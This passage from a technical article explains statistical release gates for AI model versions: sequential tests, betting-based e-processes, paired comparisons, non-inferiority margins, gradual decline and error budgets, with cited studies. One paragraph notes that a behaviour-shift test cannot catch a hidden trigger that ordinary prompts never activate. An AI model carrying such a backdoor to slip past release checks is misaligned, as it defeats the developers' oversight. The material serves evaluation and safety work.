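For the good version, the log ratio ends at −2.9444 with probability 95% and at +2.9444 with probability 5%, an average of −2.6500. The average change per trial is 0.0002 × 1.6094 − 0.9998 × 0.00080048 = −0.00047843. The expected number of trials is therefore

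$$\frac{-2.6500}{-0.00047843}\approx 5{,}500$$

For the bad version, the final average is +2.6500 and the change per trial is 0.001 × 1.6094 − 0.999 × 0.00080048 = 0.00080976, so

$$\frac{2.6500}{0.00080976}\approx 3{,}300$$

The fixed plan needs 9,150 trials in both cases.

The approximation assumes that the ratio stops exactly on a boundary, but in this example a single failure multiplies the ratio by five and usually carries it well past 19. An exact calculation gives somewhat longer tests, about 5,800 trials for the good version and 4,000 for the bad one, so the savings are 37% and 56%.

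| True failure rate | Passes the fixed plan | Passes Wald's test | Average trials in Wald's test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 4,600 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 96% | 97% | 5,800 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 52% | 54% | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 500 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | 1,500 |

The true risks also differ slightly from the intended ones. The risk of a false hold is 2.9%, but the risk of a false release is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. A developer that needs to meet the limit strictly can move the lower boundary from 1/19 to 1/20, which raises the minimum from 3,679 to 3,743 trials.

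Wald's test has the smallest expected number of trials at the good and bad rates among all tests with the same two error probabilities. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to AI agents, where each trial means paying for a complete run. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, Wald's test reduced the number of trials by 78%. The tests in *AgentAssay* concern much higher failure rates than the running example. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% pass rate, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one.

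### When the savings matter

The number of trials needed varies widely around the average. About 14% of tests on the good version would still be undecided after 9,150 trials, as would about a third of tests on a version at half the ceiling. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) warns that classical sequential plans have no upper limit on the number of trials. The standard therefore sets a maximum sample size before inspection starts and adjusts the plan to control both risks.

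A developer could instead stop at 9,150 trials and hold any candidate still undecided. This cannot increase false releases, but it lowers the good version's chance of passing from 97% to 84%. Releasing undecided candidates at that point would remove the lower boundary's protection.

ISO puts the largest possible saving at 85%, for batches of very good quality, but recommends sequential plans only when testing an item is expensive compared with organising the inspection. A sequential plan may take longer than a fixed one if each test is slow and many can run at once, and an AI developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. If computing is cheap and an automated grader checks the replies, the developer may save little by stopping early. If experts must read every reply, avoiding 3,400 readings per good version is worth some delay.

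The order of the trials also matters. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the standard, assumes that failures occur randomly and independently. Test sets often group prompts by topic. If medication questions come last, a candidate may pass at trial 3,679 before answering any of them. The developer should shuffle the whole set before testing, though shuffling does not make paraphrases of one prompt independent.

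### Testing as betting

Wald's test can also be described as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the candidate's failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 conversations. Before each conversation, the gambler stakes a fraction *s* of their current wealth on a success. A failure loses the stake, and a success earns *s*/999 of that wealth.

These odds are fair if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and they favour the house if it is higher. The gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1 if the version is bad, whatever bets they place. A large gain is therefore evidence that the version is not bad.

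An *e-value* is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a running version, such as the gambler's wealth, that keeps this property whenever the test stops. *Ville's inequality* gives the limit on errors:

$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le \alpha$$

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the gambler had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 units, they could stop there and expect to finish with more than the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a game that is at best fair. A gate that releases a candidate only when the wealth reaches 20 therefore passes a bad version at most 5% of the time, however often the developer checks the results.

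Two choices of stake reproduce tests already described. Staking everything each time gives the zero-failure plan, because the gambler goes bankrupt at the first failure and reaches a wealth of 20 after 2,995 straight successes. A gambler who stakes 80% each time loses that share at each failure and multiplies the wealth by 1.0008 at each success. This wealth is the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio, and it reaches 20 after 3,743 successes if there are no failures.

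### What e-processes add to Wald's test

Wald's test needs a specific good failure rate, which is 1 in 5,000 in the example. A version that fails once in 2,000 conversations also meets the requirement, but an 80% stake is too large for it, so the gambler's wealth tends to shrink and may never reach 20. The wealth would grow slowly with a 50% stake.

The gambler doesn't have to know the right stake. The gambler can divide the starting money equally between an 80% strategy and a 50% strategy and count the combined wealth. The version at half the ceiling then passes after at most about 24,000 trials on average. The good version needs at most about 7,700, compared with 6,300 if all the money follows the 80% strategy. The gambler can also adjust the stake based on the results so far, as long as each stake is set before the next result arrives. A poor choice of stake means more trials but never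 raises the 5% risk.

The developer can also choose when to stop. If the wealth stands at 8 when the budget runs out, the developer can report that number, hold the candidate, and resume the same test next week. Checking the wealth only after every 500 conversations is equally safe, so the developer can run trials in parallel batches. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

The bet provides no rule for holding a candidate. To stop testing bad versions early, a developer can run a second bet against the hypothesis that the candidate is good, and hold the candidate if the second bet's wealth reaches 20 before the first's does. This also limits the chance of holding a good candidate to 5%.

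Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to reduce the number of human labels needed. An AI judge predicts which version answered each question correctly, and people check questions one at a time until the evidence shows whether accuracy has risen, fallen or stayed within a tolerance. On updates tested with a large set of multiple-choice questions, the method made no wrong decisions and needed less than a fifth of the labels required by random selection without a judge.

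The same study shows how the choice of questions limits the size of the bets. A common sampling rule seldom selects questions on which the judge is confident, so the answer carries a large weight when it does select one. A surprising answer could then wipe out the gambler's wealth, so every bet must stay small even if no such answer ever comes. In the multiple-choice tests, that rule needed more than nine times as many labels as the method Zhou and colleagues propose.

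### The behavioural shift test

Richter and colleagues presented their test at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It asks whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version. The tester sends the same prompts to both models and scores each reply between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0: D(P,P')\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: D(P,P')>\varepsilon$$

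where *P* and *P′* are the distributions of the two models' scores, *D* is a distance between them, and ε is the largest change the tester will tolerate.

A small neural network trains on earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart, then bets on the next batch. If the network can separate the scores by more than the tolerance allows, the wealth grows, and the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. The distance *D* measures how well the best network of this type could separate the scores.

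Richter and colleagues started with Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe replies to remove its safety training and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They tested every checkpoint against the original model 48 times, with no tolerance (ε = 0) and up to 2,000 samples per test. The test detected almost 80% of changes even in the checkpoints closest to the original, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When they compared unchanged models with themselves on up to 4,000 samples, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

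To choose a tolerance, the researchers measured how far ordinary changes move the scores. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, such as raising the temperature, gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in all 24 runs. The most toxic of the five, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

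In a translation audit, the researchers set the tolerance ε at 0.0072, the change in scores caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs. In a second audit with larger models, adding examples changed the scores much more, so ε was 0.0604, and the test found no change above that tolerance in 600 samples. The test's result depends heavily on the reference change used to set ε.

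The test would make a poor release gate for the running example, for two reasons. First, its 5% guarantee limits false alarms about models that have not changed beyond the tolerance, but does not generally limit how often the test misses a harmful change within a given number of samples. So if the test raises no alarm, the developer cannot conclude that the candidate meets the requirement.

The second problem is that serious failures are rare. Suppose the score is 1 for a serious failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. The distance between the two distributions is then below 0.0008, well within even the strict tolerance of 0.0038. With no tolerance, the test could eventually detect the change, but 2,000 conversations would contain only about two failures. The changes it detected with hundreds of prompts were shifts in the whole distribution of scores.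 Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

### Releasing an answer and releasing a version

"Release" can also mean outputting a single answer. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems that write an answer, check it with an imperfect evaluator and revise it, repeating until they output an answer. Each revision gives the evaluator another chance to approve a wrong answer. If every check has at least a 5% chance of wrongly approving an answer, regardless of what happened before, ten checks give at least a 39% chance of releasing a wrong answer.

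The rule compares each answer's score with the scores of a pool of earlier wrong answers that the evaluator had rated highly. It converts each comparison into a bet against the hypothesis that the system cannot solve the task. The system outputs its current answer when the wealth from these bets reaches 1/α, and gives no answer if it runs out of attempts first.

Cho and Sun tested the rule on programming tasks, with up to ten attempts per task. The system had access to 30 tests for each program, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. With α = 10%, the rule released no answers on the 30 tasks the system never solved and released answers on 77% of the 148 tasks it did solve. A rule based on the model's confidence wrongly released an answer on 77% of the unsolved tasks. A perfect score was weak evidence that an answer was correct, because 24 of the 170 wrong answers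 in the pool also had perfect scores, so the rule required several good scores in a row before releasing an answer.

The 10% limit applies only to tasks that the system cannot solve, while the requirement for a version covers all its uses. Suppose 2% of conversations contain such a task. A rule that wrongly answers 10% of them produces 2 wrong answers per 1,000 conversations. If each counts as a serious failure, the version exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 even though the answer rule meets its 10% limit. Wrong answers to tasks the system could have solved would add to the 2 per 1,000.

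An answer rule is best treated as part of the version, just as a filter is. The developer runs the candidate with the rule on and counts the serious failures that still reach the user. Changing α or the pool of wrong answers creates a new version, which needs its own release decision. A version that passes its gate will still give some wrong answers, so it may also need an answer rule.

### One candidate and many

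If all 26 versions in a year were good, Wald's test would use about 150,000 conversations instead of 238,000. But each bad candidate would still have about a 5% chance of passing, so the risk would add up over the year as it does with the fixed plan.

A developer can continue a test only if the version is unchanged. If the developer holds a candidate and later adds more trials to the same bet, the total risk of releasing it stays at 5%. If the developer resets the wealth to 1 and tries again, each attempt carries a new 5% risk, as resubmission does under a fixed plan. The gate should therefore record every trial, including those from tests that ended in a hold.

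A repaired candidate is a different version, so the developer must start a new bet. Wealth earned on version 12 is not evidence about version 13 unless the developer makes further assumptions about how the two are related. Testing several candidates in parallel and releasing the first to reach 20 raises the chance of a false release, just as repeated attempts do. With ten bad candidates and a 5% risk for each, that chance is up to 40%.

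Zhou and colleagues say that a developer who evaluates many updates must correct for the number of tests. Lindon likewise says that when AI agents run one experiment after another, an anytime-valid test controls errors within each experiment, but the series needs its own error control.

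## Comparison with the version in service, and gradual decline

A ceiling of 1 failure in 1,000 still lets a developer replace a good version with a worse one that meets the ceiling. To prevent that, the developer also needs a requirement relative to the version in service.

### Running both versions on the same items

The developer could test the two versions on separate samples, but it is usually much cheaper to give both the same items and compare the results item by item. Suppose each item has a pass or fail result. Let *P_b* be the probability that only the old version passes an item, and *P_c* the probability that only the new one does. The loss in pass rate is then *P_b* − *P_c*, and the variance of the difference on one item is

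$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=P_b+P_c-(P_b-P_c)^2$$

Items on which the versions agree add nothing to this variance. If the two versions were tested on separate samples, the variance would be γ(1 − γ) + β(1 − β), where γ and β are their pass rates. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for a language model and a compressed copy of it: both pass about 50% of items, and they disagree on about 10%. The paired variance is then 0.10 instead of 0.50, so the developer needs a fifth as many items.

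The more alike two versions are, the fewer test items it takes to compare them. Suppose the developer will tolerate a loss of at most 1 percentage point, wants at most a 5% chance of releasing a version that loses more, and wants an equally good version to pass 90% of the time. The developer then needs about 8.56 × (*P_b* + *P_c*) / 0.01² items, where *P_b* + *P_c* is the proportion of items that only one of the two versions gets right.

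| Share of items on which the versions disagree | Items needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% (unrelated versions, each passing half the items) | 42,800 |
| 20% | 17,100 |
| 10% | 8,600 |
| 2% | 1,700 |

This saving is limited because the same model can give different results from one run to the next. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scores changed. Moving it to different hardware or serving software, which in theory should not affect its answers, changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of scores. The researchers attribute these changes to rounding errors that depend on how the computer carries out the calculation.

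### McNemar's test

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the disagreements matter when deciding whether two paired proportions differ. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the test is the same as checking whether a coin is fair. Statisticians also call this exact form a *sign test*.

Kübler and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after storing some of its intermediate results at lower precision. These are the counts over 25,282 benchmark items:

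| | Original passes | Original fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Modified version passes** | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| **Modified version fails** | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The modified version lost 1,241 items and gained 1,042, a net loss of 0.79 percentage points. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 1,241 of the 2,283 changes would be losses about once in 60,000 attempts. If the developer had treated the two pass rates as coming from separate samples, the calculated chance of a loss this large would have been 1 in 27.

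The number of disagreements alone is a weak indicator of quality. Another compressed version of the same model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items, nearly as many as the 9.0% above, but it got 1,095 items wrong that the original got right and 1,106 right that the original got wrong.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved one large benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original and two compressed versions. The method suits compression, which adds small errors to an otherwise identical model. It is riskier for a retrained model, which may fail questions that the previous version always got right.

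The coin comparison also assumes that the items are independent. *The Frontier Must Grow* tested each generation of a small model against the one before on 889 programming questions built from 25 templates. In one series, the third generation won 99 questions and lost 55. By a sign test, a lead that large would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 attempts. When the analysis allowed for questions from the same template being won or lost together, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The same happened in two of the other three series.

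Choosing test items because the old version failed them also distorts the comparison. That exam consisted of questions the original model had missed, so the first generation could hardly score lower, and it appeared to improve in all four series. On a new exam without this selection, its gain was not significant in any series. Developers often turn reported failures into test cases, and a test set made mainly of such cases will favour almost any new version.

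### Superiority and non-inferiority

McNemar's test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a candidate is worse than the version in service. If a gate releases every candidate that doesn't raise an alarm, a smaller test is easier to pass because it is less likely to detect a real loss. Suppose that, on a test of 100 items, a candidate fails six that the current version passes and passes four that the current version fails. This doesn't raise an alarm, because if each of those ten differences were equally likely to favor either version, six or more would go against the candidate 38% of the time. But the 95% upper bound on the loss is about 7 percentage points.

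A stricter gate makes the candidate prove its case. Let Δ be the new pass rate minus the old one, and δ the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss the developer will accept. The gate starts from one of these hypotheses and releases the candidate only if the data contradict it:

- **Superiority:** the candidate is no better than the old version (Δ ≤ 0).
- **Non-inferiority:** the candidate is worse by at least the margin (Δ ≤ −δ).

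A candidate passes the non-inferiority test if the upper confidence bound on its loss is below the margin. In the table of counts, the estimated loss is 0.79 points and the 95% upper bound is 1.10. The modified version would fail with a margin of 1 point and pass with a margin of 2, even though it is almost certainly worse than the original. So a candidate can pass despite clear evidence of decline, as long as the decline is smaller than the margin.

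In the running example, suppose the version in service fails in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. The developer sets the margin at another 1 in 2,000, so the worst acceptable candidate fails at the ceiling rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer needs roughly 34,000 pairs if an equally good candidate never fails in the same conversations as the old version, and about 17,000 if the two share half their failures. Both figures are rough because the larger test would contain only about 34 disagreements and the smaller one about nine.

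The comparison needs fewer test cases when both versions fail on the same ones, but it does not detect those shared failures. If both versions mishandle the same medication question, that pair counts as a tie. The developer therefore still has to check the candidate's failure rate against the ceiling.

### Performance on small samples

Zeloni and colleagues simulated their AGO gate alongside a simple rule. The old version passed 86.5% of cases on average, and the new version was 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better, depending on the scenario. The simple rule released the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old version's. The AGO gate released it if the probability of a loss above 3 points was below 40%, sent it to a human reviewer if the probability was between 40% and 80%, and blocked it above 80%. Each row below is based on 1,000 simulated comparisons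 per scenario.

| Test cases | Worse candidates released by the simple rule | Worse candidates released by AGO | Unchanged candidates released by AGO | Better candidates released by AGO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 52.7% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

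Both gates release many worse candidates, mainly because the samples are small. Even with 200 cases per version, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A candidate that is truly 5 points worse passes the simple rule if sampling error shifts the measured difference at least 2 points in its favor, which happens about 29% of the time.

A larger sample would reduce the share of these candidates released. By the same approximation, the simple rule would release about 11% of them with 1,000 cases and 4% with 2,000, and the AGO gate would release about 7% and 2%. Testing both versions on the same cases would also help. The simulation drew the two versions' results independently, and the gate analyses them as independent. If the versions shared test cases and disagreed on 10% of them, the simple rule would release about 18% of the worse candidates with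 200 cases.

The AGO gate's high release rate also comes from its threshold, which allows a release even when there is a 39% chance that the loss exceeds the margin. A candidate exactly 3 points worse would pass the gate about 40% of the time however large the sample, and the simple rule half the time. When Zeloni and colleagues raised the threshold for release from 40% to 50%, the gate released 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, no better than the simple rule.

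A threshold of 5% would make the gate behave much like a standard non-inferiority test. With 200 cases, it would release only about 1% of the worse candidates, but also only about 22% of the unchanged ones. To release 90% of unchanged candidates at that threshold, the developer would need about 2,200 cases per version, or about 950 if both versions were tested on the same cases and disagreed on 10% of them.

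Treating the runs as independent overstates the uncertainty and pulls the computed probability towards 50%, which sends more candidates to review but blocks fewer of them. Zeloni and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe it as a cautious choice that leads to more reviews and blocks.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a non-inferiority gate on AI agents that repeatedly revise their own instructions and tools. They used three benchmarks and two models, with 200 validation questions and 30 rounds of proposed changes. They compared it with a greedy gate, which accepts any change with a higher validation score. Of the changes the greedy gate accepted, 45.6% brought no improvement on separate test questions, compared with 2.8% for the non-inferiority gate. The non-inferiority gate accepted only 11% to 21% of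 the changes that would have helped, while the greedy gate accepted 38% to 60%, but it finished with a slightly larger average gain because it kept almost all of its progress.

### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority gate limits the loss at each release, but not the total loss if every candidate is compared only with its predecessor. A loss of half a point per release is within a one-point margin, but it adds up to 13 points after 26 releases. Specialists in drug trials call this decline *bio-creep*, which occurs when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved.

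A larger test makes gradual decline worse because it more reliably confirms that each small loss is within the margin. With about 8,600 paired items, a one-point margin and 10% disagreement, a candidate that is half a point worse than the version in service passes about 43% of the time. Testing 26 such candidates in a year would therefore lower performance by about 5.6 points. With four times as many items, each would pass 90% of the time and the yearly loss would be about 11.7 points.

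A gate can also have a low error rate while small losses accumulate. Gao and colleagues count an accepted change as an error only if its loss reaches a margin of 10 points, so three accepted changes could each lose 9 points without counting as errors. Their lower bound on the agent's final gain therefore subtracts up to the full margin for every accepted change. In their experiments, however, the score hardly ever fell, and the largest drop within a run averaged 0.05 points.

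In the running example, the ceiling on serious failures limits the decline. If the first version fails once in 10,000 conversations and each release adds one more failure per 10,000, the tenth version is at the ceiling and further decline should fail the absolute gate. By then, serious failures are ten times as common as in the first version. Qualities without a ceiling, such as accuracy or tone, have no such limit on their decline.

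A decline can also affect only one kind of task. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data. To catch this, a developer must compare each category separately and choose a reference for each comparison.

### Approval policies for medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the choice of reference in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). At the time, US regulators were considering whether manufacturers could update machine-learning medical software under rules agreed in advance. The three biostatisticians imagined a manufacturer that proposes a new model, which may be worse, at every time step. Each model has a *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a *specificity*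 (the share of healthy patients it clears).

An update is *acceptable* relative to an earlier model if it is no more than a margin worse on either measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues compared six policies, with a margin of 5 percentage points:

- **Fixed** keeps the first model.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the first model, with a 5% chance of error.
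- **Reset** tests each candidate against the latest approved model, with a 5% chance of error.
- **BAC** tests each candidate against every earlier approved model and limits the *bad approval count*.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but limits two ratios, the *bad approval ratio* and the *bad benchmark ratio*.

A *bad approval* is the approval of a model that is unacceptable relative to at least one earlier approved model. This definition covers gradual decline, because a model can be acceptable relative to its predecessor but unacceptable relative to one from ten steps earlier. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which was 15 time steps in the simulations. BAC keeps this count at or below 0.2.

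For the ratios, Feng and colleagues define a *benchmark* as an approved model that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. A *bad benchmark* is one that is not really superior. Within the window,

$$\text{bad approval ratio}=\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}},\qquad \text{bad benchmark ratio}=\frac{\text{bad benchmarks}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}}$$

Two bad approvals and four new benchmarks give a bad approval ratio of 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4. New benchmarks increase the denominator, so a manufacturer that makes real progress may take more risks. The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable relative to each other. BABR limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator, which is easier to guarantee than a limit on the expected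 ratio.

### Many comparisons for one candidate

Under BAC, a late candidate may have to be tested against a dozen earlier models. Dividing the permitted error among a dozen tests would make each one very strict. *Gate-keeping* avoids this by running the tests in a fixed order, from the oldest model to the newest, and stopping at the first failure.

Suppose a candidate is acceptable relative to version 1 but not to version 4. The policy can wrongly approve it only if the candidate passes the test against version 4. If that test has a 1% error rate, the chance of a wrong approval is at most 1%, however many tests come before or after. Each test can therefore use the full error rate allowed for that candidate.

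Each comparison is also group-sequential, with several planned looks as patient data accumulate. If the candidate has not passed by the end of its maximum waiting time, the policy drops it. If another model is approved during the wait, the candidate must also pass a test against that model. The policy accounts for these extra tests when the candidate enters.

The error rates allowed for the candidates within a window must total at most 20%, or about 1.3% each if divided equally among 15 candidates. The policy can reuse this allowance once earlier tests leave the window. BABR also increases it with each new benchmark, which is a form of alpha-investing.

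### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, the quality of 200 successive proposed models declined slowly. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the currently approved model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was therefore acceptable relative to the approved model, but approving any two in a row lowered both measures.

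In the second, the models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the approved model on both measures. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in any window, and the sensitivity of the approved models.

| Policy | Slow decline: bad approvals | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
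|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 15.00 | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset, which resembles the usual comparison with the version in service, lost about 7 points on both measures under slow decline. This could happen even without any test errors. Baseline prevented that loss but failed when the models first improved and then declined, because a model could lose most of the earlier gains and still compare well with the weak first model.

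BAC and BABR did well in both cases, but they were slower to approve large improvements, and their average sensitivity was 1 to 2 points below that of Reset. When the manufacturer simply retrained one model on more and more data, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, since even a slow policy eventually approved a much better model.

The zeros in the table are not conclusive, because no bad approvals in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of runs. The guarantee itself allows up to 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps, so a developer with 26 candidates a year could expect up to about 0.35 a year. Feng and colleagues do not think an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

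### Which earlier version to use as the reference

Comparing a candidate with every approved version takes more testing as the series grows. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) examines a method that needs fewer comparisons, for systems that rewrite their own prompts and put every accepted prompt into use. This method compares the candidate's performance on each category of task with the current version's, the starting version's, or the best recorded so far.

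If the gate compares each new version with a fixed starting level, the possible loss does not grow with the number of releases. The estimates for the starting level and the new version may each be off by up to *ε*, and the gate tolerates an estimated loss of *η*, so the true loss is at most *η* + 2*ε*. With a tolerance of 1 point and estimates accurate to half a point, the loss is at most 2 points, whether after 26 releases or 260. If the gate uses the record instead, the same bound holds relative to the best level reached. Hamm and Zhang prove that a gate that compares new versions only with the current one has no such bound, and that a category can lose most of its score in small steps while the average rises.

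In their simulations, each run had six categories, 300 proposed changes and a tolerance of 5 points. When changes that helped one category often hurt another, a gate that compared each change with the current version let some category fall more than 20 points below its start in 20% to 58% of runs. This happened in under 1% of runs when the gate used the starting level or the record instead. Comparing with the starting level did not protect later gains, though. Some category fell more than 20 points below its own best level in up to 66% of those runs, compared with at most 2% when the gate used the record.

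Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model rewrite a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs adopted a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the first prompt on some task. None of these losses was still visible in the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them all. No such loss occurred in the 30 runs that checked each category against the starting level or the record, or in the 15 that checked against the current version. But those 15 runs accepted only about four changes each, too few for small losses to build up, so the evidence for accumulation comes from the proof and the simulations.

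Category checks slowed progress here too. The average score rose by 0.44 with no check, 0.37 when categories were checked against their starting level, and 0.34 when they were checked against their record. A record taken from noisy estimates also tends to be too high, because the best of many results usually includes some luck. A developer can reduce this problem by using the benchmark rule from Feng and colleagues, which changes the benchmark only when a new version has proved superior to it. Each candidate is then compared with both the version in service and the benchmark.

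### The assumption of a constant population

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested cases where they change, using candidates that were always worse than the approved model on average. When performance rose and fell over time but every candidate stayed worse than the approved model, BAC made only 0.02 bad approvals per window. When candidates were better at some times and worse at others, BAC approved bad models, and its average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first model.

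An AI developer could easily face the second situation. Suppose a new version is better at homework help and worse at travel planning. It might score higher than the old version on conversations from May but lower on conversations from August. The right choice depends on which months the requirement covers.

Unlike a hospital, the developer can keep the old versions and run them on this month's conversations, so a change in use since their release does not distort the comparison. Comparing stored scores from different months would confuse changes in the model with changes in its users. But even a fair comparison does not show which version will be better next month.

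Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), the journal version of the study, excludes software whose predictions affect the outcome it predicts. Replies in a conversation have this kind of effect, since each one influences what the user writes next, and replaying old conversations captures little of it. In a later paper, *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, Feng concludes that approval policies based on hypothesis tests can control their error rate only if the data are stable over time, which is unlikely in practice.

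## Keeping the risk bounded over an unlimited series of versions

If every bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, a developer that keeps proposing bad candidates will almost certainly release one eventually. To limit the risk over the whole series, the developer can fix a total probability of false release, the *error budget*, and give each version a share of it.

### The error budget

Suppose version *r* may be falsely released with probability at most δ_*r*, and these shares add up to at most δ. Let *A_r* be the event that version *r* violates the requirement and still passes. Then

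$$P(\text{any false release})=P\Big(\bigcup_r A_r\Big)\;\le\;\sum_r P(A_r)\;\le\;\sum_r \delta_r\;\le\;\delta$$

The first step is the *union bound*, also called the Bonferroni inequality. The probability of at least one false release is never more than the sum of each version's probability of a false release, because the sum counts an outcome with two false releases twice. This is true whether or not the versions are related. If versions 7 and 8 share a fault that the tests tend to miss, their false releases tend to happen together, and the sum overstates the risk.

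Assuming that errors are independent across versions would save very few test conversations. *An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2024) describes the Šidák correction, which multiplies the probabilities of avoiding each error instead of adding the probabilities of error. For 26 versions and a 5% budget, it raises each version's share from 0.192% to 0.197%. A zero-failure test would then need about 6,225 conversations instead of 6,250.

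The bound requires each test's chance of passing a bad version to stay within its share of the total risk, whatever the earlier results, because developers use those results to choose the next version. If the developer freezes a version before drawing new test conversations, nothing learned from earlier tests can help a bad version pass. A stored test set doesn't give this protection, since developers can tune a version to it.

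### What the budget costs

A zero-failure test with a failure-rate ceiling of 1 in 1,000 stays within its share δ_*r* of the total risk if the number of trials, *n*, satisfies 0.999^*n* ≤ δ_*r*. This requires about 1,000 × ln(1/δ_*r*) trials, so halving the share adds about 693 trials.

Dividing a 5% risk budget equally among 26 versions raises the number of trials each version needs from 2,995 to about 6,250, and the budget runs out after one year. A developer could start a new 5% budget every January, but the upper bound on the total risk over ten years would then be 50%.

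Another way to divide the budget is

$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these shares never add up to more than δ, however long the series lasts. Later versions get smaller shares, so they need longer tests.

| Version | Trials with an equal split over 26 versions | Trials with the endless split |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6,250 | 3,490 |
| 5 | 6,250 | 6,710 |
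| 10 | 6,250 | 8,090 |
| 26 | 6,250 | 10,000 |
| 100 | no budget left | 12,700 |
| 260 (ten years) | no budget left | 14,600 |
| Total for the first 26 | 162,500 | 213,000 |

The endless split requires about 31% more trials in the first year. Cutting the budget from 5% to 0.5% is also feasible, since it adds about 2,300 trials per version under either split.

The larger problem is false holds. A version that fails once in 5,000 conversations has a 55% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure, but only a 29% chance with 6,250 trials and a 14% chance with 10,000. To give that version a 96% chance of passing under the equal split, the developer needs about 18,630 trials with up to seven failures allowed, roughly twice the 9,150 trials needed at a 5% risk per version.

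A betting test needs a similar increase. The gambler's wealth must reach 520 instead of 20 before the gate releases the candidate, and the good version needs about 13,100 trials on average instead of 6,300.

### Budget that a release gives back

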